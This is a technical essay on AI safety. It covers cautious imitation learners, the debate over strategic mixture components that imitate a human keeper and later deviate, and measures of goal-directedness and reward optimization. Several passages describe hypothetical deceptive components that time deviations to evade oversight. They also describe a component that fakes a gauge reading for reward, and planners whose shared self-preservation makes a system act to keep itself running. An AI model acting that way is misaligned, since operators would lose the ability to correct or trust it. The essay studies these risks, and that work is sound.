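The theorem also requires that the world and the keeper respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. This condition could fail at a real dam. A keeper the system wakes at three in the morning may make worse decisions than one who has been on duty all night, and a component that knows this could time its disagreements for when the keeper is asleep.

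The same quantity $s$ limits how often the system asks questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then the expected value of $\sum_t \theta_t^3$ is at most $s$. The system can still ask infinitely many questions, but they must become rarer. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum would be finite, and the system would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

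These bounds are very loose. With two actions, $w=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the theorem guarantees nothing about even a single decision unless $P$ is below about $10^{-345}$, although, as we just saw, one step can at most double the probability. Halving $\alpha$ halves the chance of losing the correct component but multiplies $s$ by eight. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

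In their own test, the imitator did much better than the bound guarantees. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients by sending four yes-or-no requirements to a colleague, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each requirement to hold with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits on seeing strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities. With α at $10^{-14}$, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem guarantees only that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking stays below about $2\times10^{50}$. But the test had no strategic components, which would try to make the imitator ask too often or not at all.

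### How many questions

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post in which Cohen presented the work, Paul Christiano constructed a case in which a cautious system would never stop asking questions. The system has $N$ equally weighted models of a person who always acts predictably, and only one model is correct. It also faces $N$ decisions, and on each of them one model disagrees with all the others. Usually the dissenting model is a bad one that wrongly warns of disaster. But on one decision, the dissenting model is the correct one and all the others recommend a catastrophe. The system can't tell which decision this is because they all look alike, so it has to ask every time.

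With 1,000 models, that means about 1,000 questions. The number of questions grows with $1/w$, but the log-loss bound for an ordinary mixture grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, so it would be ten bits. Christiano guessed that a correct model of a human might have a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen agreed that the number of questions could not grow more slowly than $1/w$ in such a case, and said that the bound he had proved was worse.

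But Cohen thought the case was very different from the early stages of learning. If the system first saw a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more weight than the correct one would have predicted a different paragraph. As long as each answer removes a large fraction of the wrong models, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of wrong models. The models that survive this stage can all predict the person correctly, and any that go wrong later do so deliberately. From then on, the important quantity is the ratio of their weight to the correct model's weight, and Cohen thought an overhead proportional to that ratio would be acceptable.

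Christiano was much less sure that the ratio would be small. If the models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended one took 100 more bits to specify than an effective strategic one. The ratio would then be $2^{100}$, and a system that asked one question a second would need more than $10^{22}$ years.

Cohen replied that one question is still enough to stop a single strategic component with $2^{100}$ times the weight of the truth, as long as α is low enough to keep the truth in the set. It takes many questions when many such components deviate at different times. Christiano answered that if one strategic program is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there must be about $2^{100}$ strategic programs that are also shorter than the intended one, since one could add useless bits to the first. Cohen accepted this.

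They then disagreed about when strategic components would deviate. Cohen argued that the components have no reason to take turns. Spreading out their deviations would use up the keeper's patience, but only the components still waiting would benefit. Each one would prefer a moment that matters, so many would choose the same moments, and one answer from the keeper would count against all of them. Christiano thought competent planners would avoid a crowded moment if the system was likely to ask then and unlikely to ask at another one. Cohen replied that the system asks when a heavily weighted component deviates, not at moments fixed in advance, so no moment is safe for a planner while the true hypothesis remains in the set. On that account, the planner's best hope is that others will waste the keeper's time first and the operators will then raise α.

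Evan Hubinger asked why the strategic components couldn't all copy the true hypothesis until it fell out of the set, and then deviate together. Components that make the same forecasts keep the same relative weights, so copying alone can't remove the true hypothesis if α is low enough to include it at the start. If α is too high, the true hypothesis may be missing from the start, and the components could deviate immediately.

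Cohen also doubted that strategic components would have more weight than honest ones. A strategic model has to work out what the person would do and then decide whether to deviate, so he expected the part that works out the truth to be a shorter program on its own. Christiano pointed out that part of a computation isn't always shorter than the whole. A short program can generate and run a longer one, which is then part of the computation but takes more bits to write down. He added that if the honest part were always shorter, the cautious system would be unnecessary, since one could just use the simplest model. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he was working on the problem in case it was wrong.

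### A simpler rule for predictable humans

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule whose downside is easier to see. It assumes that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that the models make definite predictions. It also assumes that the correct model is known to have a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and the strategic models a combined weight of at most $\varepsilon$. The system can therefore discard every model with a weight below $\delta$, and does so.

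At each step, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the prior weights of the surviving models that predict 0 and 1, respectively. The system does 0 if $p_0$ is greater than $p_1+\varepsilon$, or if no surviving model predicts 1. It does 1 under the same conditions with 0 and 1 swapped, and otherwise asks. If one side leads by more than $\varepsilon$, it would still lead if every strategic model were removed. If all surviving models agree, the correct one is among them.

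While the surviving weight is much larger than $\varepsilon$, the system asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of that weight. This stage takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. After that, at most about $\varepsilon/\delta$ models remain, and each answer removes at least one. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is one in a billion, the first stage takes about 20 questions and the second about 1,000.

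Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for predictable humans. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number of answers needed to grow with the square of $\varepsilon/\delta$, because a strategic model could deviate by shifting probabilities slightly, which takes many answers to detect. He thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more, which would make Kosoy's rule as impractical as the original.

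Her rule also assumes that any predictor made only of honest models is safe, and she admitted that this assumption could fail. A sequence of actions may be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless model. For instance, one model might open the upper sluice because it predicts that the lower one will be open, and another might close the lower one because it predicts that the upper one will be closed.

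### Choosing a prior that favours the demonstrator

To use either rule, someone has to know roughly how much prior weight, $w$, the correct model has. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but say they can offer no general guidance on estimating $w$. Suppose there are a million models with equal weights, and α is 0.001. Only 1,000 pass the threshold, and if the system breaks ties at random, the correct model has a one in 1,000 chance of being among them. If it isn't, and all the others have agreed with it so far but then open the sluice on the same day, the system opens it without asking. To be sure of keeping the correct model from the start, α has to be a millionth or less.

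One remedy is to let the system watch the demonstrator for a long time before it acts, then use the resulting weights as the new prior. Cohen and colleagues suggest this and expect it to help unless most models behave very similarly during that period, but strategic models would behave that way.

The alternative is to choose a prior in which strategic models start with less weight. Kosoy proposed one that addresses reasoners in simulated universes, whose advantage comes from a short rule for reading out the data. Her prior first draws a program by the usual weighting and then passes its output through a randomly chosen machine with many states. The program represents the physics and the random machine represents the reading rule, so even a complicated reading rule reduces a hypothesis's weight only slightly. Christiano found this approach frightening because he expected an attacker to exploit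 any flaw the designer had missed. Kosoy replied that most flaws would help the honest model about as much as the strategic ones. Reasoners who evolved in a universe that the flaw gave too much weight would tend to share the flaw, and so would target other universes like their own.

Even a well-chosen prior may not contain a correct model. Cohen argues for realizability on the grounds that an imitator can be larger than the person it imitates, so it doesn't have to contain a model of the whole world, including itself. This removes one obstacle in principle, but Cohen and colleagues write that in practice some mismatch will always remain between a person and any computational model of that person. They hope that an imitator with a good approximation in its set of models would also keep bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved this.

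Even a small mismatch could eventually remove the best honest model from the set. Suppose it scores 0.01 bits worse on each of the keeper's answers than a strategic model that better predicts the keeper's habits. After 10,000 answers the honest model is 100 bits behind, and as the gap keeps growing, no fixed α would keep it in the set forever. An exactly correct model wouldn't be expected to fall behind in this way, because no rival can score better than the truth on average.

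In practice, it is also unclear where the rival models would come from, because training a neural network normally produces only one. Kosoy suggested training several from different random starting points and asking whenever they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process are likely to behave very similarly, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

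### The case that imitation is safe anyway

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, even without such a rule. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had that control. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well. So they think anyone who predicts that an imitator would cause extinction should have to make every step of the argument plausible.

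This places the burden of proof sensibly, but it doesn't by itself exclude a strategic component. A component that copies the keeper for a million days and then floods the valley still imitates the keeper very accurately on average.

Christiano's argument about simulated reasoners supports such a component better than the other five objections that Cohen and Hutter answer. They reply with the honest shortcut, a predictor that uses the reasoners' distribution over important worlds directly, without simulating the reasoners. They claim that the shortcut is much simpler, because the reasoners' hypothesis must also specify whatever would make the reasoners persist with a scheme whose success they could never verify.

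Cohen and Hutter add that if the reasoners' explanation were simpler, we should believe it about our own observations. This reply is less persuasive than their comparison of lengths, since people already know that their observations have a physical source. However, Cohen and Hutter don't calculate either length. Christiano considers it possible, but not likely, that his argument is correct for the advanced systems people will build.

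Their conclusion covers imitation only. They contrast it with reinforcement learning, where training rewards a system for results and not for resembling a human, and they think that capable long-term planners of that kind may well be dangerous. (Systems that reward training keeps close to an imitator fall somewhere in between.)

In another reply, Cohen and Hutter consider a neural network containing a planner that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Such a network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner is useful only for approving that part's output every time, and a constant "yes" would work equally well. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to gradually remove the planner, though they say that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's design. A static mixture can't benefit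 from this process, because Bayesian updating never changes its components.

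## What it would mean for a mixture to want something

Suppose that the component that copies the keeper for a million days and then floods the valley has 60 per cent of the weight. People may start to say that the mixture wants a flood. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- "A component wants X" is about one program in the mixture, whatever its weight.
- "The mixture behaves as if it wants X" is about the combined output, whatever produces it.
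- "The mixture wants X" is about the whole system, and it implies that the aim belongs to the whole and not just to some part of it.

A planner with 1 per cent of the mixture's weight may want a flood even if the mixture never behaves as if it wants one. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to want something, and so about when a system's behaviour justifies saying that it does. To apply any of their accounts, we first have to know how the mixture turns its weights into actions.

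### From weights to actions

Suppose water can leave the dam by a left or a right channel. Each channel has an upper gate and a lower gate, and water flows through it only if both are open. The system opens one upper gate on Monday and one lower gate on Tuesday. Component A opens the left gate on both days and component B opens the right gate on both days. They have equal weights and make the same forecasts, so readings from the river never change their weights.

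The system could use the interventional update and redraw a component each day, as Ortega and Braun's control rule does. The four combinations left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right are then equally likely. In two of them, the system opens the upper gate of one channel and the lower gate of the other, and no water flows. The system fails half the time, although either component would always succeed alone. The system would never fail if it drew one component on Monday and kept it.

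The longer a plan is, the more likely redrawing is to make it fail. If a channel has $n$ gates and A has weight $w$, a system that redraws each day succeeds with probability $w^n+(1-w)^n$.

| Weight of A | Success with 2 gates, redrawing | Success with 10 gates, redrawing | Success when keeping one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 35% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% | 100% |

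A system that redraws can also achieve things that no component could. If water flowed only when the two open gates belonged to different channels, A and B would each fail every time, and so would a system that drew one of them and kept it. A system that redrew would succeed half the time.

The components in this example ignore what has already happened. Suppose B were instead a planner that wanted water to flow and didn't care which channel it used. If A had opened the upper left gate on Monday, B would open the lower left gate on Tuesday. Redrawing does little harm when the components have the same aim and each can finish what another has started.

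Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, study the version that keeps one component. They compare it to sortition, the ancient Athenian practice of choosing officials by lot. In their theory, an agent is just a function from histories to probabilities of actions, so it has no memory in which to store the result of a draw. They get the same behaviour from a formula. Let $P_i(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that agent $i$ gave to the actions in the history $h$. The mixture takes action $a$ next with probability

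$$\bar\pi(a\mid h)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(ha)}{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(h)},$$

where $ha$ is the history with $a$ added. (If none of the agents could have produced $h$, the mixture chooses at random.) On Monday the formula gives each upper gate a probability of one half. If the system opens the left one, $P_A(h)$ is 1 and $P_B(h)$ is 0, so it is certain to open the left gate on Tuesday. This is ordinary conditioning on the system's own actions.

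The formula averages the probabilities of whole courses of action. Redrawing averages the components' probabilities for the next action alone, with weights that past actions don't affect. Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ be the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Alexander and colleagues prove that, whenever these expectations exist,

$$V^{\bar\pi}_{\mu}=\sum_i w_i\,V^{\pi_i}_{\mu}.$$

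If a flow of water is worth 1, A and B each have an expected reward of 1, and so does their mixture. The system that redraws has an expected reward of only 0.5, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Alexander and colleagues conclude that their way of mixing agents avoids emergent behaviour, in the sense that combining the agents can't compound their weaknesses or their strengths. But this result is about expected reward, so the mixture's actions could still show a pattern that none of the components aims at.

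### Whether an aim helps to predict it

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and desires if doing so helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well by reacting to each position, without looking ahead, may be very hard to describe as a mechanism, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of what the program does.

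Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a device directly, by a rule that gives probabilities to its next output. They describe an agent by a utility function $u$ and a planner that takes one of the best actions for $u$ except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. Since an observer doesn't know which device or which aim is the right one, the observer averages over many of each:

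$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of inputs to the system, $y$ is the sequence of its outputs, and $\pi_u$ averages over different values of $\varepsilon$. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent aimed to reach one of the balloons. The table gives losses in natural-log units of about 1.44 bits each, and a lower loss means a better prediction.

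| Movement of the triangle | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The roundabout trip still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and something following a simple reaction rule would rarely get there. Random movement fits neither an agent nor a simple reaction rule well, and gets an 8 per cent probability of coming from an agent.

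The observer's formula $M_g$ is a static mixture of agent-like hypotheses. It can predict a triangle that wants the red balloon, but the observer's calculations don't move the triangle, and nobody would say that the formula wants the balloon. So containing planners, even with most of the weight on one of them, doesn't seem to be enough for a mixture to want something.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a measure that is a matter of degree. They begin with a candidate utility function $U$. For each level of expected utility that a system could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent agents of every level of competence that pursue $U$ and have no other regularities. The measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the success of the best of these policies at predicting the system's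 decisions, minus the success of guessing uniformly:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big].$$

$\Pi_U$ is the set of policies just described, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is whatever decision $D$ can depend on, and $|D|$ is the number of options. For a single decision, these policies choose option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s])$, where $\beta$ represents competence.

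In their example, a mouse smells cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the mouse's MEG is 0.28 bits (0.19 in natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing something from avoiding it. If the mouse can't affect whether it gets the cheese, it scores zero however it moves.

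The two measures can disagree badly on a small problem. Suppose the system at the dam only chooses each day whether to open the sluice, always in the same circumstances, and the possible aims are "open" and "shut". If it opens the sluice on $k$ days out of $T$, the formulas that Orseau and colleagues used for the triangle give

$$M_d=M_g=\frac{k!\,(T-k)!}{(T+1)!}.$$

The probability that it is an agent therefore stays at exactly one half, even if it opens the sluice every day for a century. Under MEG, the same system scores 1 bit a day for the aim of keeping the sluice open. We can't conclude much from either figure, because a jammed sluice would get both if we mistakenly counted the jam as a decision.

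### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The jammed sluice fails this test. So does the paper's example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, because the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In their own example, a mouse stands on ice, with cheese to the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way, so if it sets off to the right it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped three times in four, a mouse that had learned this would set off to the left. The test assumes that the system can find out about the change, for example over repeated trials.

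Whether something counts as an agent depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. An ordinary thermostat doesn't count, because it won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers does, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains a policy by reward as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

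They also distinguish what a system values for itself from what it values as a means. To test this, they cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, and see whether the mouse still responds to changes in the ice. The mouse doesn't, so it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. A real decision must also stop responding to changes in the world when they cut it off from all its effects, because there is then nothing left to adapt for.

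MacDermott and colleagues object that this method requires someone to label some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which other variables behave. The same mouse counts as an agent in a diagram with these labels but not in an equivalent diagram without them. Kenton and colleagues, in turn, raise two objections to Orseau and colleagues. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, there is hardly anything to compress, as the sluice example shows. And a measure based only on behaviour will misclassify some rocks that happen to behave like agents.

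### Stored aims and group attitudes

Another family of accounts, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor did much to develop, holds that a system wants something only if an internal representation of that thing guides its behaviour. We could test for this by finding the representation, changing it, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. MacDermott and colleagues concede that examining a system's internals could have advantages over their own measure. It could identify what the system is aiming at even in circumstances that nobody has observed, but the techniques for doing this with neural networks are still immature.

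A mixture is easier to inspect, at least in principle, when its components are readable programs. A planner whose goal is a low reservoir may contain a line that scores low water highly. Reversing that line changes the planner's choices, and changes the mixture's output in proportion to the planner's weight. The rest of the mixture is only an update rule, a list of weights and some way of choosing actions, none of which represents a water level. On this account, any aims in a static mixture are its components' aims.

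In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have attitudes of its own. Their argument begins with a voting problem that can also arise in a mixture. Suppose a mixture has three equally weighted components. The first predicts with certainty that the river will rise tonight and that the gate is cracked, the second that the river will rise but the gate is not cracked, and the third that the gate is cracked but the river will not rise. The mixture gives a rise a probability of 2/3, a crack 2/3, and both together 1/3. These probabilities are consistent. But if the operators log every claim that gets more than 50 per cent, they will record that the river will rise, that the gate is cracked, and that these are not both true, which is inconsistent.

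A committee that noticed this could let its views on the separate questions settle the combined one. It would then act on the belief that both are true, although two of its three members reject that belief. List and Pettit think that a group that keeps its views consistent in this way can have an attitude on a question that we can't infer from its members' views on that question alone, even though their views on all the questions together still determine it.

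A mixture doesn't do anything like this. Its probability for a rise and a crack together is the weighted average of the components' probabilities for that. The weights depend on how well the components forecast other things in the past, so we need their records as well as their current forecasts. Once we have both, there is no further attitude to explain. The operators could add a procedure for correcting the log, but any group agent would then be the mixture together with the procedure.

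### Nearly all the weight on one planner

If a planner that wants the sluice shut has 99 per cent of the weight, the remaining component always opens it, and the system draws a component afresh each day, the system shuts the sluice with probability 0.99. Its MEG for that aim is 0.92 bits a day out of a possible 1, so "it wants the sluice shut" predicts its behaviour very well. It would also pass the test of Kenton and colleagues, because if engineers swapped the "open" and "shut" levers and the planner found out, the system would change levers. Reversing the planner's stored aim would change the probability of opening the sluice by 0.99.

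All the accounts based on finding an aim identify the same one, the planner's. The mixture inherits that aim only to the extent that the planner controls the output. If the system draws a component each day, there is a 63 per cent chance that the other component acts at least once in 100 days, and one opening might be enough to drown somebody. If the system draws once and keeps the result, only the planner acts in 99 runs out of 100, and the other run shows no trace of the planner's aim.

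The planner may also lose its weight. If its forecasts start to fail and a planner with a different aim replaces it, the mixture will look to an observer as if it has changed its mind, although neither planner has changed. Orseau and colleagues allow for this by letting their agent switch aims occasionally. In one test, their triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The loss is 64.5 when the triangle is modelled as a device, 92.1 as an agent with one fixed aim, and 30.3 as an agent that can switch. So a mixture may keep looking like a single agent while its weight passes from one planner to another, provided this doesn't happen too often.

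### Two planners with opposed aims

Now suppose two planners have half the weight each, and one wants the sluice open while the other wants it shut. If the system draws a planner again each day, its behavior is a series of coin tosses. Its MEG is zero for either aim, even though a competent planner chooses every action.

Even Kenton and colleagues' test can fail to detect them. If engineers swap the "open" and "shut" levers and both planners find out, each will switch levers, but with equal weights the system will still pull each lever half the time. If the weights were 60 and 40, the probability of pulling one lever would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and an experimenter who ran enough trials would notice.

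For any agent, Alexander and colleagues define a dual, which acts as the agent would if it sought punishments and avoided rewards. They prove that an equal mixture of an agent and its dual acts the same way if we reverse the sign of every reward. They also show that any agent with this symmetry behaves exactly like an equal mixture of some agent and its dual in every history it could produce. An agent that ignores rewards also has this symmetry, so we can't always tell from behaviour whether a system contains two opposed planners or one that is indifferent to rewards.

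If the system draws one planner and keeps it, the sluice is open every day in half of its runs and shut every day in the other half. The MEG for "open" is still zero, because the two halves cancel out. But the MEG for keeping the sluice as it was on the first day is nine bits over ten days. The most random policy that always achieves this aim tosses a coin on the first day and then repeats the result, which is what the system does. Encoding ten days of behaviour takes ten bits under uniform guessing and one bit under this policy. By this measure, the system has a strong aim, consistency, that neither planner has.

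An experiment could show that this aim is spurious. Suppose the engineers hold the sluice shut on the first day whatever the system does. If the planner that wants the sluice open is in charge, the system will open it on the second day, whereas a system that wanted consistency would leave it shut. MacDermott and colleagues expect that changing the circumstances in this way could help separate true goals from ones that merely fit the usual behaviour, but they leave this for later work.

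### Many planners with one intermediate aim

Suppose 100 planners have equal weights, and each wants to water a different farm. In summer, each would send all the water to its own farm. In winter, they all want the sluice shut, because none of them can succeed unless the reservoir is full by May.

In the winter, the system keeps the sluice shut for all ten weekly decisions, however it draws its components. Its MEG for a full reservoir is ten bits, the maximum. In the summer, if the system redraws for every decision, it sends water to the farms at random, and its MEG for supplying each farm is zero. To an observer, it seems to want a full reservoir but to have no goal for how the water is used.

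MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that covers the winter. Let $D$ be some decisions and $T$ a later outcome, and suppose the decisions can affect $T$ only through some intermediate variables $S$. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

The decisions look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final one. In the example, the winter decisions affect the harvests only through the reservoir's level in May. They also score ten bits for the harvest at each of the 100 farms, because a full reservoir helps every farm and the measure ignores the size of the benefit. So we can infer from the winter decisions that the planners share the aim of filling the reservoir, but we can learn nothing about which farms they favour.

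The condition on $S$ matters because, if the planners could also influence the harvest in some other way, they might want a full reservoir in some years and an empty one in others, and their behaviour might not look aimed at any particular level.

We could show that nobody wants a full reservoir for its own sake by building a pipeline that supplies every farm from somewhere else. Once the planners learned of it, they would no longer have a reason to keep the sluice shut. But the result depends on what the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out what an agent ultimately values, their method labels the nearest remaining causes of that thing as what the agent values. A model that followed the dam only until May would show one agent that valued a full reservoir.

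They report a similar error when two agents share a single utility. In their example of a robot that helps a human, the method finds the causal relations correctly but assigns all the decisions to one agent. They treat this as a fault to fix, which it clearly is for a human and a robot, but less obviously for 100 planners who use the same sluice and agree all winter.

A mixture of planners can seem to have an aim because its planners share intermediate aims, such as resources and self-preservation. This case worries me most because no single planner needs much weight. If planners that disagree about everything else all need the operators to leave the system running, the mixture will act to keep itself running. Redrawing the planner won't prevent this, since each planner can continue what the others have begun.

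### Weights that adapt when no component does

The last example is a mixture with no planners. One component, L, always pulls the left lever and assigns probability 0.9 to the water falling after a left pull and 0.1 after a right pull. The other, R, always pulls the right lever and swaps these two probabilities. The components start with equal weights. The system redraws a component every day and updates the weights only on whether the water falls.

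Suppose the left lever always lowers the water and the right lever never does. Whichever lever the system pulls, the result multiplies L's odds against R by nine. After three days the odds are 729 to 1, and the system almost always pulls the left lever. If the engineers then swap the levers' connections, the odds return to even after three more days, and after another three they are 729 to 1 in favour of R. The system has changed its behaviour to keep lowering the water, although each component has pulled the same lever throughout.

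The components are like the thermostat, and the update rule is like its designers. Under the simple version of Kenton and colleagues' test, the whole mixture therefore counts as an agent, though it adapts slowly. A static mixture never discounts old evidence, so after a year with the original connections it would need another year with the new ones to return to even odds.

Their stricter condition gives a different result. Suppose both levers are disconnected and the water falls every day. A left pull seems to confirm L, and a right pull seems to confirm R, so the system usually settles on whichever lever it happened to pull early on. If the water never falls, each pull counts against the component that made it, and the system keeps changing levers. Its choice of lever still depends on whether the water falls, even though the levers do nothing, so on a strict reading it isn't adapting for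 the sake of its effect on the water.

There is another reason to doubt that this mixture wants low water. If we swap the two components' actions, so that the one that predicts the left lever will lower the water always pulls the right lever, the same updates lead the system to keep the water high. The update rule gives more weight to components that forecast accurately, regardless of the water level. The apparent aim comes from how each component pairs an action with a forecast. Whoever chose the components chose that pairing, perhaps unintentionally.

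We can also describe this mixture as something that never adapts. The record determines the weights, so the system is one fixed function from histories to probabilities of actions. In the example, "changing its policy" means only that the function gives different outputs for different histories. The mechanism adapts only if we count the weights as part of it rather than as a summary of the record. MacDermott and colleagues complain of this arbitrariness. It also applies to people, who want things even though we could describe a person's brain at birth as a fixed function from experiences to behaviour.

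### What would support each claim

To support the claim that a component wants something, we would have to examine the component itself, for example by reading its program, changing the aim we think it has, or running it alone in a world where its actions have different effects. A large weight is no evidence, since a table of constants can have one too. The mixture's behaviour is weak evidence, as the opposed planners show.

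To claim that the mixture behaves as if it wants something, we need successful predictions, preferably made in advance. We also have to specify how the system draws its components and over what period, because the same 50/50 mixture can look like a coin or a determined planner. The target should be something outside the system, such as the level of the reservoir, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG for some utility function over its own actions. We may have looked at the wrong variable, so a low score proves little. A high score holds only for the circumstances in which we measured it, so we should change what the actions do and measure again. Whether a reward function can represent the behaviour at all is a separate question.

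On Dennett's view, reliable prediction of this kind is good reason to say that the mixture wants something, but no amount of it is enough for someone who requires a stored aim. A reasonable intermediate test is to remove each component in turn and rescale the other weights. When we remove the planner with 99 per cent of the weight, its aim disappears, so that aim was never the mixture's in any interesting sense. The aim of filling the reservoir survives the removal of any one of the 100 planners, and the system would also find another way to fill it if the levers changed.

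That is the best case here for saying that a mixture wants something its components don't want for its own sake. But we can also describe the same winter by saying that most of the weight belongs to planners that need a full reservoir. This description is more useful because it also implies that the agreement will end in May.

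## When a reward description holds and when it fails

Engineers often express a system's purpose as a reward, a number that arrives after each action, and say that the system maximises its expected total. Suppose the dam's operators award a point for every day a gauge shows less than four metres of water, and after a year the system keeps it below that level almost every day. "It maximises reward" could then mean that the points determined which components have weight, that the system acts as if it were trying to get as many points as possible, or that something in the system really is trying to get points. People easily confuse these claims, but each can be true while the others are false.

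### Selection by a score

An ordinary Bayesian mixture receives no points, but log loss serves as its score because it determines the weights. The mixture still doesn't act to keep that loss low. Suppose an inspector visits one gate a day. The reading at the steady gate never changes, so the best forecast has no loss, while the reading at the erratic gate is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so even the best forecast loses one bit. Two components forecast both gates optimally, but one always visits the steady gate and has a weight of 0.3, and the other always visits the erratic gate and has a weight of 0.7. Their weights never change under the interventional update, so a system that draws a component afresh each day loses an average of 0.7 bits a day indefinitely. A planner that minimized loss would visit the steady gate every day and lose nothing. The update only rescales the weights after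 a reading arrives, and doesn't compare the losses that different visits would bring.

The same mistake is more tempting when the score is a reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the common expectation that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, will produce a system that cares about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were probably about rubbish. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it. On this view, reward controls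 how training changes the system and doesn't measure how good an outcome is.

Training selects systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these systems need not care about reward. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, and the animals mostly care about other things. He adds that training, like the sieve with the green balls, also selects whatever always accompanies the reward, such as reaching red objects if the goal is the only red object around.

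His argument about selection applies to a static mixture, but his argument about the button doesn't, because nothing strengthens or weakens the computations inside a component. Suppose each component runs a simulated dam by itself, and every point it earns doubles its weight. One component's goal is to keep the valley dry, another's is to get a low gauge reading, and a third opens the sluice out of habit whenever it rains. In a year of trials with a working gauge, all three earn the same number of points. Points alone determine the weights, yet the component that aims for a low reading gains no weight relative to the other two.

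Now suppose that on some days the river is too high to control and the gauge is uncovered, so a component could push the float down by hand. Only the component that wants a low reading does this. If the trials include ten such days, its odds against the component that wants a dry valley rise by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Critics answer Turner with roughly this argument. When the task and the reward require different actions, a system that understands its situation well will get more reward by doing whatever brings reward, so training that includes such cases should favour that behaviour.

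Turner replies to this too, arguing that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the policy with the most reward require a learner that tries every action, and that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. In his view, an agent that already cares about rubbish will avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about. This argument requires the agent to care about rubbish before it can press the button. A static mixture has no such order, because the component whose goal is a low reading is there from the start.

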